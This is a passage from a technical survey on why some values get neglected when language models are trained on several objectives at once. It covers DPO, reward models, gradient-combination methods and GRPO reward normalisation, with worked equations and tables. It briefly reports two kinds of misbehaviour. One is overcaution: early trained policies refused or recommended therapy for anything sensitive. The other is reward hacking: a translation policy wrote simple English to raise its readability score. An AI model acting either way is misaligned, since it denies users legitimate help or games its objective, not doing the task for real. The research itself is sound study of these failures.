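At an early stage of the same Anthropic project, training favoured the value with less data. Many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, even though the dataset they describe contains more helpfulness comparisons. Their explanation is that a flat refusal scores well on almost any harmful request, so a policy only has to recognise such requests, whereas being helpful takes a much wider range of skills. They partly solved the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

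In their analysis of DPO on persona statements, Im and Li precisely define one way a behaviour can be easy to learn. For each behaviour $i$, they average the model's final hidden vectors for the statements that fit the persona and subtract the average for those that don't. The length of the resulting vector $b_i$ is the behaviour's distinguishability, which measures how far apart the model already places the two kinds of statement.

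The first update follows the average of these vectors over the $m$ behaviours, $\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i b_i$. Im and Li turn each behaviour's gain from it, which is proportional to $\bar b \cdot b_i$, into a priority level:

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b \cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b \rVert\,\lVert b_* \rVert}$$

where $b_*$ is the longest of the vectors. The denominator is the same for every behaviour, so only $\bar b \cdot b_i$ affects the ranking. Distinguishability counts twice in that product, because a behaviour with a long vector both pulls the average towards itself and gains more from a given update. Suppose two behaviours have orthogonal vectors of lengths 2 and 1. Their priority levels are 0.89 and 0.22, so the first behaviour gains four times as much from the same number of examples.

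In the two-behaviour runs on Llama-2-7B, the formula predicted a large gap in priority between "risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that", and a small gap between "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam". As predicted, the training losses separated clearly for the first pair and stayed close together for the second. The proof covers only the model's last layer, but the same pattern appeared when all the parameters were trained for one pass over the data. It also appeared in Mistral-7B with other behaviours. With two pairs per model, these results are more an illustration of the formula than a thorough test.

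Im and Li gave every behaviour the same number of statements, so their formula has no place for shares. The extension to unequal counts is ours, and it requires only one change to their derivation. At the first step, every example has the same factor of one half, so each behaviour's vector enters the update in proportion to its number of examples. The plain average becomes a share-weighted one:

$$\bar b_q = \sum_i q_i\,b_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{\bar b_q \cdot b_i}{\lVert \bar b_q \rVert\,\lVert b_* \rVert}$$

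This assumes that each behaviour still has as many fitting statements as non-fitting ones. For two behaviours with orthogonal vectors, the gains are proportional to $q_1\lVert b_1\rVert^2$ and $q_2\lVert b_2\rVert^2$. A behaviour with 5% of the examples gains as much as one with 95% if its vector is about 4.4 times as long (the square root of 19). If its vector is only half as long, its gain is 1/76 as large. Values that are both sparse and hard to distinguish should therefore do worst, and counting pairs alone would not identify them.

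Im and Li did not test this extension experimentally. It also covers only the first update, and they found that training makes the fitting and non-fitting statements easier to tell apart, so the vectors change as training proceeds. Values in a chat dataset are even further from the setting they studied. Honesty shows in the wording of long responses rather than in a single yes or no, and one pair of averages can't measure how easy it is to distinguish. The formula gives a reason to expect that a value's share of the data and its ease of being distinguished multiply, but it can't yet predict how far honesty will lag behind helpfulness in a real training run.

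### When labels conflict on the same comparison

A small share does more lasting damage when a single reward has to fit contradictory labels. Suppose that 95% of the labels on a comparison favour response A and 5% favour response B, and that nothing in the prompt explains the difference. Let $z$ be the difference in reward between A and B. The average loss is

$$-0.95\log\sigma(z) - 0.05\log\sigma(-z)$$

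and it is lowest where $\sigma(z) = 0.95$, which means

$$z = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

At this point, the factor that fades as the policy fits a pair no longer helps the minority. Each label for A moves the policy with a factor of 0.05, and each label for B with a factor of 0.95. Multiplied by their shares of the labels, 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, both come to 0.0475, so they cancel exactly. The policy still orders every minority pair wrongly, and longer training can't change that because the policy has converged.

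The resulting policy is even more one-sided than the labels. In DPO, $z$ equals $\beta$ times the margin, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the best margin is about 29. This multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $19^{10}$, or about 6 trillion. Real training usually stops well before that, but a view held by 5% of annotators can easily appear in far fewer than 5% of the responses.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of skew in *No Preference Left Behind*. They turned survey questions about global issues into short dialogues and built preference pairs from people's answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The preferred opinions followed each country's distribution of answers, and the team drew the rejected opinions at random. They then trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B with DPO.

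As training continued, margins rose on test pairs that preferred the most popular opinion, but stayed negative and fell further on pairs that preferred the least popular one. Yao and colleagues attribute this to loss terms that offset each other when preferences conflict. The calculation above suggests, more specifically, that successfully minimising this loss should make those negative margins fall further.

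On a question about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people thought it was doing a somewhat good job and 8% a very bad one. If every other opinion is equally likely to be the rejected one, the best $z$ for a pair that prefers "very bad" to "somewhat good" is $\log(8/56)$, about −1.9. A policy that starts at $z = 0$ therefore has to move away from the minority's preference, whereas the margins for a value that is only learned late would rise slowly.

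DPO also moved the models away from the overall distribution of opinions. Yao and colleagues measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For Pythia-2.8B on the American data, the distance was 0.122 after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 0.352 after DPO.

The proposed alternative, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, has the model state an opinion first and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss fits the distribution of opinions, and another applies DPO to the responses given the opinion. With this method, margins rose for both the most and the least popular opinions, and the distance fell to 0.068. The minority opinions were as rare as before, but the model no longer had to fit contradictory preferences without being given the opinion behind each one, so a small share was not enough by itself to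 keep the minority margins negative.

The closest parallel for values is a pair of responses on which two criteria disagree and the prompt doesn't indicate which should decide. The parallel is limited because a model might reasonably reproduce the distribution of opinions in a country, but nobody wants a model to be honest in only 5% of its responses because honesty decided 5% of the pairs. Both models are very small by current standards. Yao and colleagues compared popular and unpopular opinions within each dataset, but did not vary the share of one opinion while holding everything else fixed.

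Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They varied each group's share of the training data, trained a single reward model on each mixture, and tested each model on each group's preferences.

| Ratio of majority to minority users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
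| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy occurred between 1:1 and 2:1. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 lowered it by only another seven points. Conflicting labels would produce this pattern, because even a slim majority determines which response gets the higher reward on a contested comparison. A delay alone would more naturally lead to a gradual decline. The two groups must have agreed on some comparisons, though, because their accuracies added up to well over 100%, and the sum would have been about 100% if they had disagreed on everything.

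The effect also appeared in the policies. Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the training for three pairs of opposing groups, starting from Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models with the original. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1, the average win rate on the minorities' preferences fell from 53% to 45%. The average on the majorities' preferences stayed at 55%, so they had no measurable gain. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the individual figures are noisy.

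A small dataset share can harm a group even when it doesn't directly lower the group's weight in the training objective. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeats the movie-review experiment, in which a majority wants positive reviews and a minority wants concise ones, but uses a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy for whichever group has the lower reward. Group size has no direct weight in that objective. The minority's scores still fell as its share shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to get close to parity with the majority, probably because a reward model trained on few examples is inaccurate. Part of the harm that seems to come from a low weight can therefore come from a lack of information, which upweighting can't supply.

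### A shared rule under a ten-to-one majority

In most datasets, people disagree about some criteria and agree about others. Lin and Brown examined such a mixture in simulated control tasks in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026). In one task, a ball moves along a corridor. The majority of simulated users want it to stay still and the minority want it to move fast, but all of them want it to keep within the corridor's boundaries. In another task, the majority want a running robot to go forwards and the minority want it to go backwards, but everyone wants it to respect a speed limit. The majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority.

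Lin and Brown trained a single reward model on the pooled preferences. It gave safe behaviour higher rewards than unsafe behaviour, so it learned the shared rule despite the imbalance. But it gave too much reward to whatever the majority wanted. When they combined the learned reward with the reward for a new task and put most of the weight on the learned reward, the agent stayed safe on every task but performed well only on tasks similar to the majority's goal.

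They proved a theorem for each half of this result. The first assumes that the penalty for unsafe behaviour is larger than anything else at stake. Every user then prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one, and with unlimited data a single reward model learns the same preference, whatever the group sizes. The second shows that once one group's share passes a certain threshold, the learned reward ranks all courses of action exactly as that group does.

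The threshold can lie anywhere between one half and almost one. It is low when the contested options are far apart in the majority's ranking and high when some of them are next to each other. A ten-to-one majority supplies about 91% of the data, which may or may not be enough to erase the minority's preferences completely. The experiments show that a strong bias can arise either way.

The result is encouraging for language models because it implies that a value on which all labels agree can survive without a majority of the data. But Lin and Brown drew their comparisons from the behaviour of both safe and unsafe agents, and every user applied the safety rule to every comparison, so the sparse value in these experiments was the minority's goal rather than safety. The result therefore provides little evidence about a value that only a few pairs involve.

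Buyl and colleagues' comparison of labels with principles suggests that real annotators are also less consistent than simulated ones. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped some of their labels, the agents trained with their own method became less safe but performed about as well on the tasks.

Lin and Brown also ran a small test with language-style data. It had one query and three categories of response, each with safe and harmful versions, and the agent chose between two ready-made responses. One simulated user supplied 80% of the preferences and the other supplied 20%. Both preferred safe responses but ranked the categories differently. An agent trained on a mixture of task reward and learned reward still chose harmful responses when the learned reward had a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 0.75 it was safe, but the majority's ranking of the categories lowered its performance on the task. This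 agrees with the results from the control tasks, but because the agent never wrote a response, the test can't show whether a language model would keep a sparse value when it generates text.

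## The view that conflicting or unequal gradients decide which value loses

Im and Li's persona experiments showed that a value can fall behind the others even when it has just as much feedback. Researchers have long studied this problem in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. Many of them think a task loses when its gradient points against the others or is much smaller than theirs. If the same is true of preference training, balancing the data will not be enough, and developers should change how they combine the gradients at each step.

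### How a value can lose with equal data

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give an example in which five values have equal losses and equally long gradients. The gradients for four of them, such as helpfulness and coherence, point in similar directions, while the gradient for harmlessness conflicts with them. If the four gradients are identical, those values act like one value with 80% of the data. If the fifth gradient also has a cosine of −0.2 with them, equal weights give progress of 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 on the fifth value, compared with 0.76 on each of the others.

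A gradient's length matters in much the same way. When two values with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ are weighted equally, a small step makes the second value worse if the cosine between the gradients is below $-\lVert g_2\rVert/\lVert g_1\rVert$. If the first gradient is five times as long as the second, this happens at any cosine below −0.2.

Policies learn some values much more strongly than others. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one value and then on another. After each stage, they measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the policy favoured the preferred response more than the original model did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness accuracy reached 95.6% after training on harmlessness first, but helpfulness accuracy reached only 67.3% after training on helpfulness first. A shortage of helpfulness labels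 probably didn't cause this gap, because the dataset labels the same comparisons for both values.

In the influential paper *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is much longer than the other and the loss also curves sharply. They accept that conflict alone does no harm, because the average of the gradients still points towards a lower average loss. But an optimizer takes each step as if the slope would stay the same, so where the loss curves sharply, a step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than the slope suggested. In a two-dimensional example, the widely used Adam optimizer stalls in a steep valley before it reaches the optimum.

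### Three ways to combine gradients

Yu and colleagues' remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each training step, it works as follows:

1. Compute a gradient $g_i$ for each task from that task's own examples.
2. If $g_i$ has a negative inner product with another task's gradient $g_j$, remove the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j$$

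3. Repeat this for the remaining tasks in random order.
4. Add up the modified gradients and take a step.

In the earlier example, the common value has 95% of the pairs and the sparse value has 5%. Their gradients, $g_c$ and $g_s$, have length 1 and a cosine of −0.2. The pooled gradient is $0.95\,g_c + 0.05\,g_s$. Projection turns its two parts into $0.95\,(g_c + 0.2\,g_s)$ and $0.05\,(g_s + 0.2\,g_c)$, so each part is now orthogonal to the other value's gradient. Progress on the sparse value rises from −0.14 to 0.048, and progress on the common value falls slightly, from 0.94 to 0.912.

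With projection, the sparse value no longer gets worse, but the common value still improves 19 times as fast, which is the ratio of their shares. Both results hold at any negative cosine, because projection multiplies each value's own contribution by the same factor, $1-\cos^2\phi$.

PCGrad as published would do better here because it averages each task's gradient over that task's own examples, so a task with few examples counts as much as any other even before projection. Equal weights alone would give each value progress of 0.4, and projection would raise that to 0.48. Compared with pooled training, the sparse value gains 0.54 from the equal weights and 0.08 from projection. A researcher who compared PCGrad only with pooled training could easily attribute both gains to projection.

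The theoretical guarantee for PCGrad is also narrow. Yu and colleagues prove that when the gradients conflict strongly enough, the curvature is high and the step is large, a PCGrad step leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary step would. How strong the conflict must be depends on the gradients' lengths, and if they are equally long, they must point in exactly opposite directions. Because the guarantee covers only the total loss, the weaker task could still do worse.

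An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses new weights at every step. It looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{c}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\, g_i \Big\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad c_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i c_i = 1$$

This vector has the same inner product with every gradient that receives a positive weight, so a small step along it improves all those values equally. Any value with zero weight improves at least as much. If the shortest vector is zero, no direction improves every value, and MGDA stops. In the two-value example, MGDA gives 0.4 to each value, as equal weights do. The 95% and 5% shares don't affect this result as long as each gradient is an average over that value's own pairs.

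MGDA's weakness is that it gives more weight to short gradients, which often belong to values the policy has already learned. Suppose that two values have orthogonal gradients, and that the policy orders pairs correctly with a probability of 95% for the first value and 50% for the second. In the simple model of DPO used earlier, their gradients have lengths 0.05 and 0.5. MGDA then gives 99% of the weight to the first value, because that value has so little left to gain that the two would not improve equally with less.

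MGDA can also stop at any point where no direction improves every value, including one that leaves a particular value far behind. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, make this criticism of both MGDA and PCGrad. Their alternative, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. Within a limited distance of it, the method looks for the update $d$ that does most for the value that gains least:

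$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert d - g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert$$

The solution adds a correction to the average gradient:

$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{g_p}{\lVert g_p\rVert}, \qquad g_p = \sum_i p_i\, g_i$$

The weights $p_i$ determine which values the correction helps, and CAGrad finds them by solving a small optimization problem with one unknown per value. When $c = 0$, there is no correction and CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent. As $c$ grows very large, CAGrad approaches MGDA.

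In the two-value example, $g_0$ can be the pooled gradient instead of the plain average. With $c = 0.4$, the whole correction goes to the sparse value.

| Method | Progress on the sparse value | Progress on the common value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | −0.14 | 0.94 |
| PCGrad on share-weighted gradients | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| CAGrad around the pooled gradient | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
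| MGDA | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| PCGrad with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The equal-weight and MGDA updates are about a third shorter than the pooled update, so an optimizer that rescales its steps, as Adam does, would recover some of the common value's lost progress.

CAGrad helps the sparse value considerably at this step, but it may not change where training ends. For $c$ below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the loss whose gradient is $g_0$. If that loss weights each value by its share of the data, CAGrad has the same targets as pooled training. It could help the model learn a value sooner, but the minority verdict would still lose on contested comparisons.

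### Versions for preference fine-tuning

In April 2026, Vári-Kakas and colleagues adapted MGDA to DPO. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by the current loss before it computes the weights:

$$\min_{c}\ \Big\lVert \sum_i c_i\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\rVert \quad\text{with}\quad c_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i c_i = 1$$

It then applies the weights to the original gradients. The loss divided by the length of the gradient roughly measures how much the model has left to learn about a value, and values with more left to learn tend to get more weight. In the example of the learned and unlearned values, the unlearned one gets 65% of the weight instead of 1%.

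That is not far from the 50% it would get from equal weights. At the start of DPO, every loss is 0.69, so the division does not change the weights. Like other rules that favour high-loss values, the method can also give almost all the weight to a value on which annotators disagree, because that value's gradient shrinks to zero while its loss stays high.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tested MGDA-Decoupled on two artificial losses with the same optimum, one shaped like a gentle bowl and the other like a steep, curved valley. It came within 0.01 of the optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for a variant of MGDA that scales every gradient to length 1 and 1,201 for equal weights. Plain MGDA stalled at the bottom of the valley, where the steep loss had almost no gradient left and therefore received nearly all the weight. Since equal weights did reach the optimum, the example shows how unequal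 gradients can delay a value but doesn't explain how they could make it lose permanently.

The team then trained two small models on UltraFeedback, using a separate DPO loss for each of the dataset's four criteria. GPT-4o compared the models' responses with the highest-scoring response to each prompt in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Criterion | Gemma 2B, untuned | Gemma, equal weights | Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled | Qwen 0.5B, untuned | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, MGDA-Decoupled |
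|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 51.0 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 20.5 | 22.3 | 23.0 |
| Honesty | 29.0 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Helpfulness | 55.6 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 17.4 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| Truthfulness | 50.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 19.6 | 20.9 | 21.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled never scored below equal weights, but its largest lead was 0.4 points with Gemma and 0.7 with Qwen. With Gemma, it was the only method that significantly improved overall quality, by 2.3 points in wins minus losses. However, the significance tests compare each method with the untuned model, not with equal weights.

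The four criteria share the same responses and partly overlap, so they probably conflicted little. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains when values are more opposed. They also oversampled the smaller datasets to give every criterion a batch at every step. Their results therefore don't show how a value with few pairs would fare in ordinary pooled training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, built on CAGrad instead. In their method, RACO, users choose a target weight $w_i$ for each value, and $g_0$ is the gradient of the weighted loss. When they tried CAGrad with target weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it put much of the correction on the value with the lower weight. They attribute such overcorrection to noisy gradients in very large models and to the unequal weights.

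RACO therefore caps each correction weight $p_i$ at the target weight $w_i$, then rescales the correction to its original length. Suppose the target weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and CAGrad would split the correction 0.4 to 0.6. The cap leaves the 0.4 alone and cuts the 0.6 to 0.2, so the less important value's share of the mixture drops from 60% to about 33%. If the whole correction goes to one value, as in the example with 95% and 5%, the rescaling undoes the cap.

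Capping usually limits the help that a low-weight value can get. That is reasonable if designers gave the value a low weight on purpose. But if they copied the weights from the dataset's proportions, the low weight is an accident of data collection, and RACO's cap would limit a correction that might have helped.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, using human judgments of quality and an automatic preference for the shorter summary. The better summary was longer in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, so these values conflict far more than those in UltraFeedback. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, a weighted DPO loss improved quality but not conciseness in Llama-3.1-8B, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best trade-offs across five weight settings in both Llama and Qwen3-4B. The cap made the most difference at the most extreme quality weights, 0.8 and 0.2, where it improved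 both quality and conciseness.

On safety data, when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than those of rival methods but much more helpful. A low weight on harmlessness is closer to the problem of a neglected value. With a weight of 0.2, GPT-5.1, judging responses primarily on harmlessness, preferred RACO's in 53–77% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. With equal weights, the range was 47–71%.

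Every pair in Chen and colleagues' experiments had a label for both values, so the amount of feedback stayed the same while the target weights varied. Their results therefore show that a value can do fairly well with a low weight if it has plenty of data.

### How much real values conflict

All these methods matter most when gradients conflict, but there is less evidence of conflict in public preference data than the theory might suggest. Kim and Lee compared the gradients of the four UltraFeedback values and found positive cosine similarities for all six pairs, from 0.39 for helpfulness and instruction-following to 0.61 for helpfulness and honesty.

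Kim and Lee also report that at about 71% of the parameters they examined, at least one of the four gradients differed in sign from the others. This seems to indicate conflict, but four unrelated gradients would disagree more often, at 87.5% of parameters, because four random signs all match only one time in eight. The percentage also counts parameters with tiny and large gradients equally. Kim and Lee say that the figures do not show that improving one value must hurt another. Every value had the same number of pairs in these measurements, so the results do not reflect differences in dataset share.

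Bhandari and colleagues measured conflict by comparing the gradients of the first and second values while the model learned the second. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, so the gradients were very close to orthogonal. Some of the first values still got worse. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4% when harmlessness training followed. The team concludes that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause, and suggests indirect drift or differences in the strength of the training signal.

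However, these cosines may be too noisy to reveal much. On UltraFeedback, training on instruction-following alone raised honesty accuracy from 50% to 84.3%, slightly more than training on honesty itself (82.4%). The two values overlap a lot, but the cosine for that run was only 0.004. Noise could explain this, because independent noise across millions of parameters is almost orthogonal. If each measured gradient contained noise three times as long as its signal, a true cosine of −0.2 would be measured as −0.02.

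Behavioural results on HH-RLHF also provide evidence that the harmlessness and helpfulness gradients conflict. Training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy from the starting model's 50% to 38.1%. With small steps, a value can get worse only if the updates, on balance, go against its gradient. Slight opposition over hundreds of steps could be enough to cause this drop, even if no single measurement shows strong opposition.

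Training on one value after another is also a harsher test of conflict than pooled training. During the second stage, the first value has no pairs, so any negative cosine between the two values' gradients makes it worse. In pooled training, with a 5% share and gradients of equal length, a cosine of −0.007 would only reduce progress on the sparse value from 0.05 to 0.043. If conflict between values is that weak, the small share would reduce progress much more than the conflict would.

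### The case for fixed weights

Sceptics doubt that developers need special ways of combining gradients, and argue that scalarization with suitable fixed weights does just as well. Part of their case is that any policy minimising a weighted sum of losses, with all weights positive, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no value can improve unless another gets worse. If the losses are convex, the converse is essentially true as well, and every Pareto-optimal policy minimises some weighted sum. In that case, given enough training, no method can beat well-chosen weights.

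Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the question has to be tested by experiment. For *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues minimised the plain sum of the task losses, without tuning the weights, and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. None of the specialised methods consistently beat this baseline on image tasks or in reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods work partly by limiting overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do.

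Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate from English into French and a second language. They varied French's share of the training batches from 10% to 90% and plotted the resulting trade-offs between the two languages. With Chinese or German as the second language, PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods all produced trade-offs on the same curve as the fixed shares, and none improved on it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training.

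The specialised methods also need more computation. Computing separate gradients for the two languages slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues used a similar amount of computing power to train a network four times as deep, results improved for both languages.

Many researchers try only a few widely spaced learning rates, which could explain why earlier papers reported gains that did not hold up. In the translation experiments, the choice of those rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as the random seed did. A new method can seem better than a baseline simply because its learning rate happened to suit it.

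*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) extended the comparison to larger image datasets. On DomainNet, which has six kinds of image, including photographs and sketches, average accuracy was 48.0% with fixed weights found by an automated search, 46.8% with equal weights, and 42.8% with either PCGrad or CAGrad. The researchers caution that the gradient methods were not designed for this kind of dataset. On face attributes, a more typical multi-task problem, all the methods were within about 0.1 points of one another.

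They also found that gradient conflict was a poor guide to performance. Conflicts often became more frequent late in training, while the loss kept falling. We should expect this if the tasks compete. At the minimum of a weighted loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so the gradients of two competing tasks point in exactly opposite directions. Frequent conflict late in training can therefore mean that the model is near the best available compromise.

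The DomainNet result also shows a risk in using tuned weights to protect a sparse value. The search chose the weights with the best average accuracy, but accuracy on infographics, already the lowest of the six domains, fell from 20.5% to 19.5%. In a wider network, it fell from 21.6% to 19.3%. Weights tuned for the best average can further harm the value that is already doing worst.

Fixed weights have other limits. When losses aren't convex, a weighted sum can miss good trade-offs whatever its weights, although Royer and colleagues did not see this cause problems in practice. The search also becomes much harder as the number of values grows. Five candidate weights for each of the 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution would give about $10^{46}$ combinations, and Royer and colleagues' automated search explores only a small part of such a space. They also found that weights that suit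 a small network usually suit a larger one of the same type, which reduces the compute needed for tuning. Even so, a method that sets its own weights in a single run is appealing.

The evidence from preference training for language models is mixed. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that equal, untuned weights came within a point of the best gradient method, which fits the sceptics' view. The best evidence against that view is Chen and colleagues' results on summaries. They tested RACO and a weighted DPO loss with the same five weight settings, and RACO reached trade-offs that the weighted loss did not.

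This advantage is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to stationary points of the same weighted loss, so the two methods have the same targets. RACO may get closer to these points in a limited number of steps or end at a better one. Tuning may also have contributed, because they chose the size of the correction separately for different models, with $c$ ranging from 0.4 to 0.8. A careful search over learning rates for the weighted loss would help to explain RACO's advantage.

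None of these comparisons includes a model trained on the natural proportions of a very uneven dataset. The closest is Xin and colleagues' experiment with 40.9 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones. Romanian made up 1.5% of the data, but the researchers never gave it less than 10% of the training batches. Both languages did best on test data when Romanian had about 30%, roughly 20 times its natural share. The gradient methods ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse, apparently because they overfitted the small Romanian dataset.

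## How reinforcement learning on several rewards can silence one of them

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses and learns from the scores they receive. Developers who care about several values often score every response on each value and add up the scores. A value can then lose its influence even if every response is scored on it, because differences in the sum come mostly from whichever score varies most.

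### How GRPO compares responses

A popular algorithm for this stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter when there is only one reward.

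The scales of the rewards matter when $R$ is their sum. Suppose that, within a group, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal weights, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$. A response that is one standard deviation more helpful than average gains 0.995 in advantage, while one that is one standard deviation more harmless gains only 0.0995. Harmlessness therefore supplies a tenth as much signal as helpfulness, despite having the same weight. A response that is one standard deviation better than average on helpfulness and two standard deviations worse on harmlessness still scores 0.8 above average, so training makes it more likely.

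Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived the general formula for large groups. If reward $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the sum has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

In the example, the correlations are 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.0995 for harmlessness. If the two rewards had a correlation below −0.1 with each other, the correlation for harmlessness would be negative, and training would reduce harmlessness, much as a large conflicting gradient can.

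The team tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its "translations" were in simple English, which scored highly for readability. In a similar test with Chinese, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When the team normalised each reward separately, the share fell to 5.6%. But the readability reward was part of the problem. After the team added a large penalty for text that wasn'tChinese, only 1.2% of the outputs from ordinary GRPO were in the wrong language.

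### When a value matters on few prompts

In the translation experiments, both rewards applied to every prompt. Suppose instead that harmlessness is relevant to only 5% of prompts, and that responses to all other prompts get the maximum harmlessness score. Then in 95% of groups, every response has the same harmlessness score. Subtracting the group mean reduces these scores to zero, so harmlessness has no effect on the advantages in those groups, whatever its weight.

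Many of the remaining groups don't help either. If harmlessness is pass or fail and the policy passes with probability $p$, all $G$ responses get the same result with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For $p = 0.9$ and groups of four, that is 66%. A batch of 512 prompts would contain about 26 on which harmlessness is at stake, and only about nine would provide a training signal for it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes the same problem with a single reward, when all the responses to a question are right or all are wrong.

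A strict reward can be just as uninformative. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail reward was above zero for only 21 of 6,000 responses. With six responses per group, at most 21 of about 1,000 groups could have produced a gradient. Some failed responses met up to 92% of the weighted criteria, so partial credit would have distinguished them from worse ones, though it can't help on prompts where the value isn't relevant.

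### Normalising each reward before adding

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It works in three steps:

1. Within each group, subtract the mean of each reward and divide by that reward's own standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised reward by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

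In the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1, each reward now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The response that was one standard deviation better on helpfulness and two worse on harmlessness gets a total of −1, so training makes it less likely.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a different benefit of separate normalisation, which is that it distinguishes winning on one reward from winning on both. With two responses and two pass/fail rewards, GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 in either case. Separate normalisation gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, before the batch step. However, separate normalisation can't settle a direct conflict between rewards. If one reward gives three responses 1, 1 and 0 and the other gives them 0, 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues expect it to preserve a signal, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly.

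The researchers compared the method with GRPO on tool calling, where a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments, and on competition mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
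| Qwen2.5-3B, tool-calling accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
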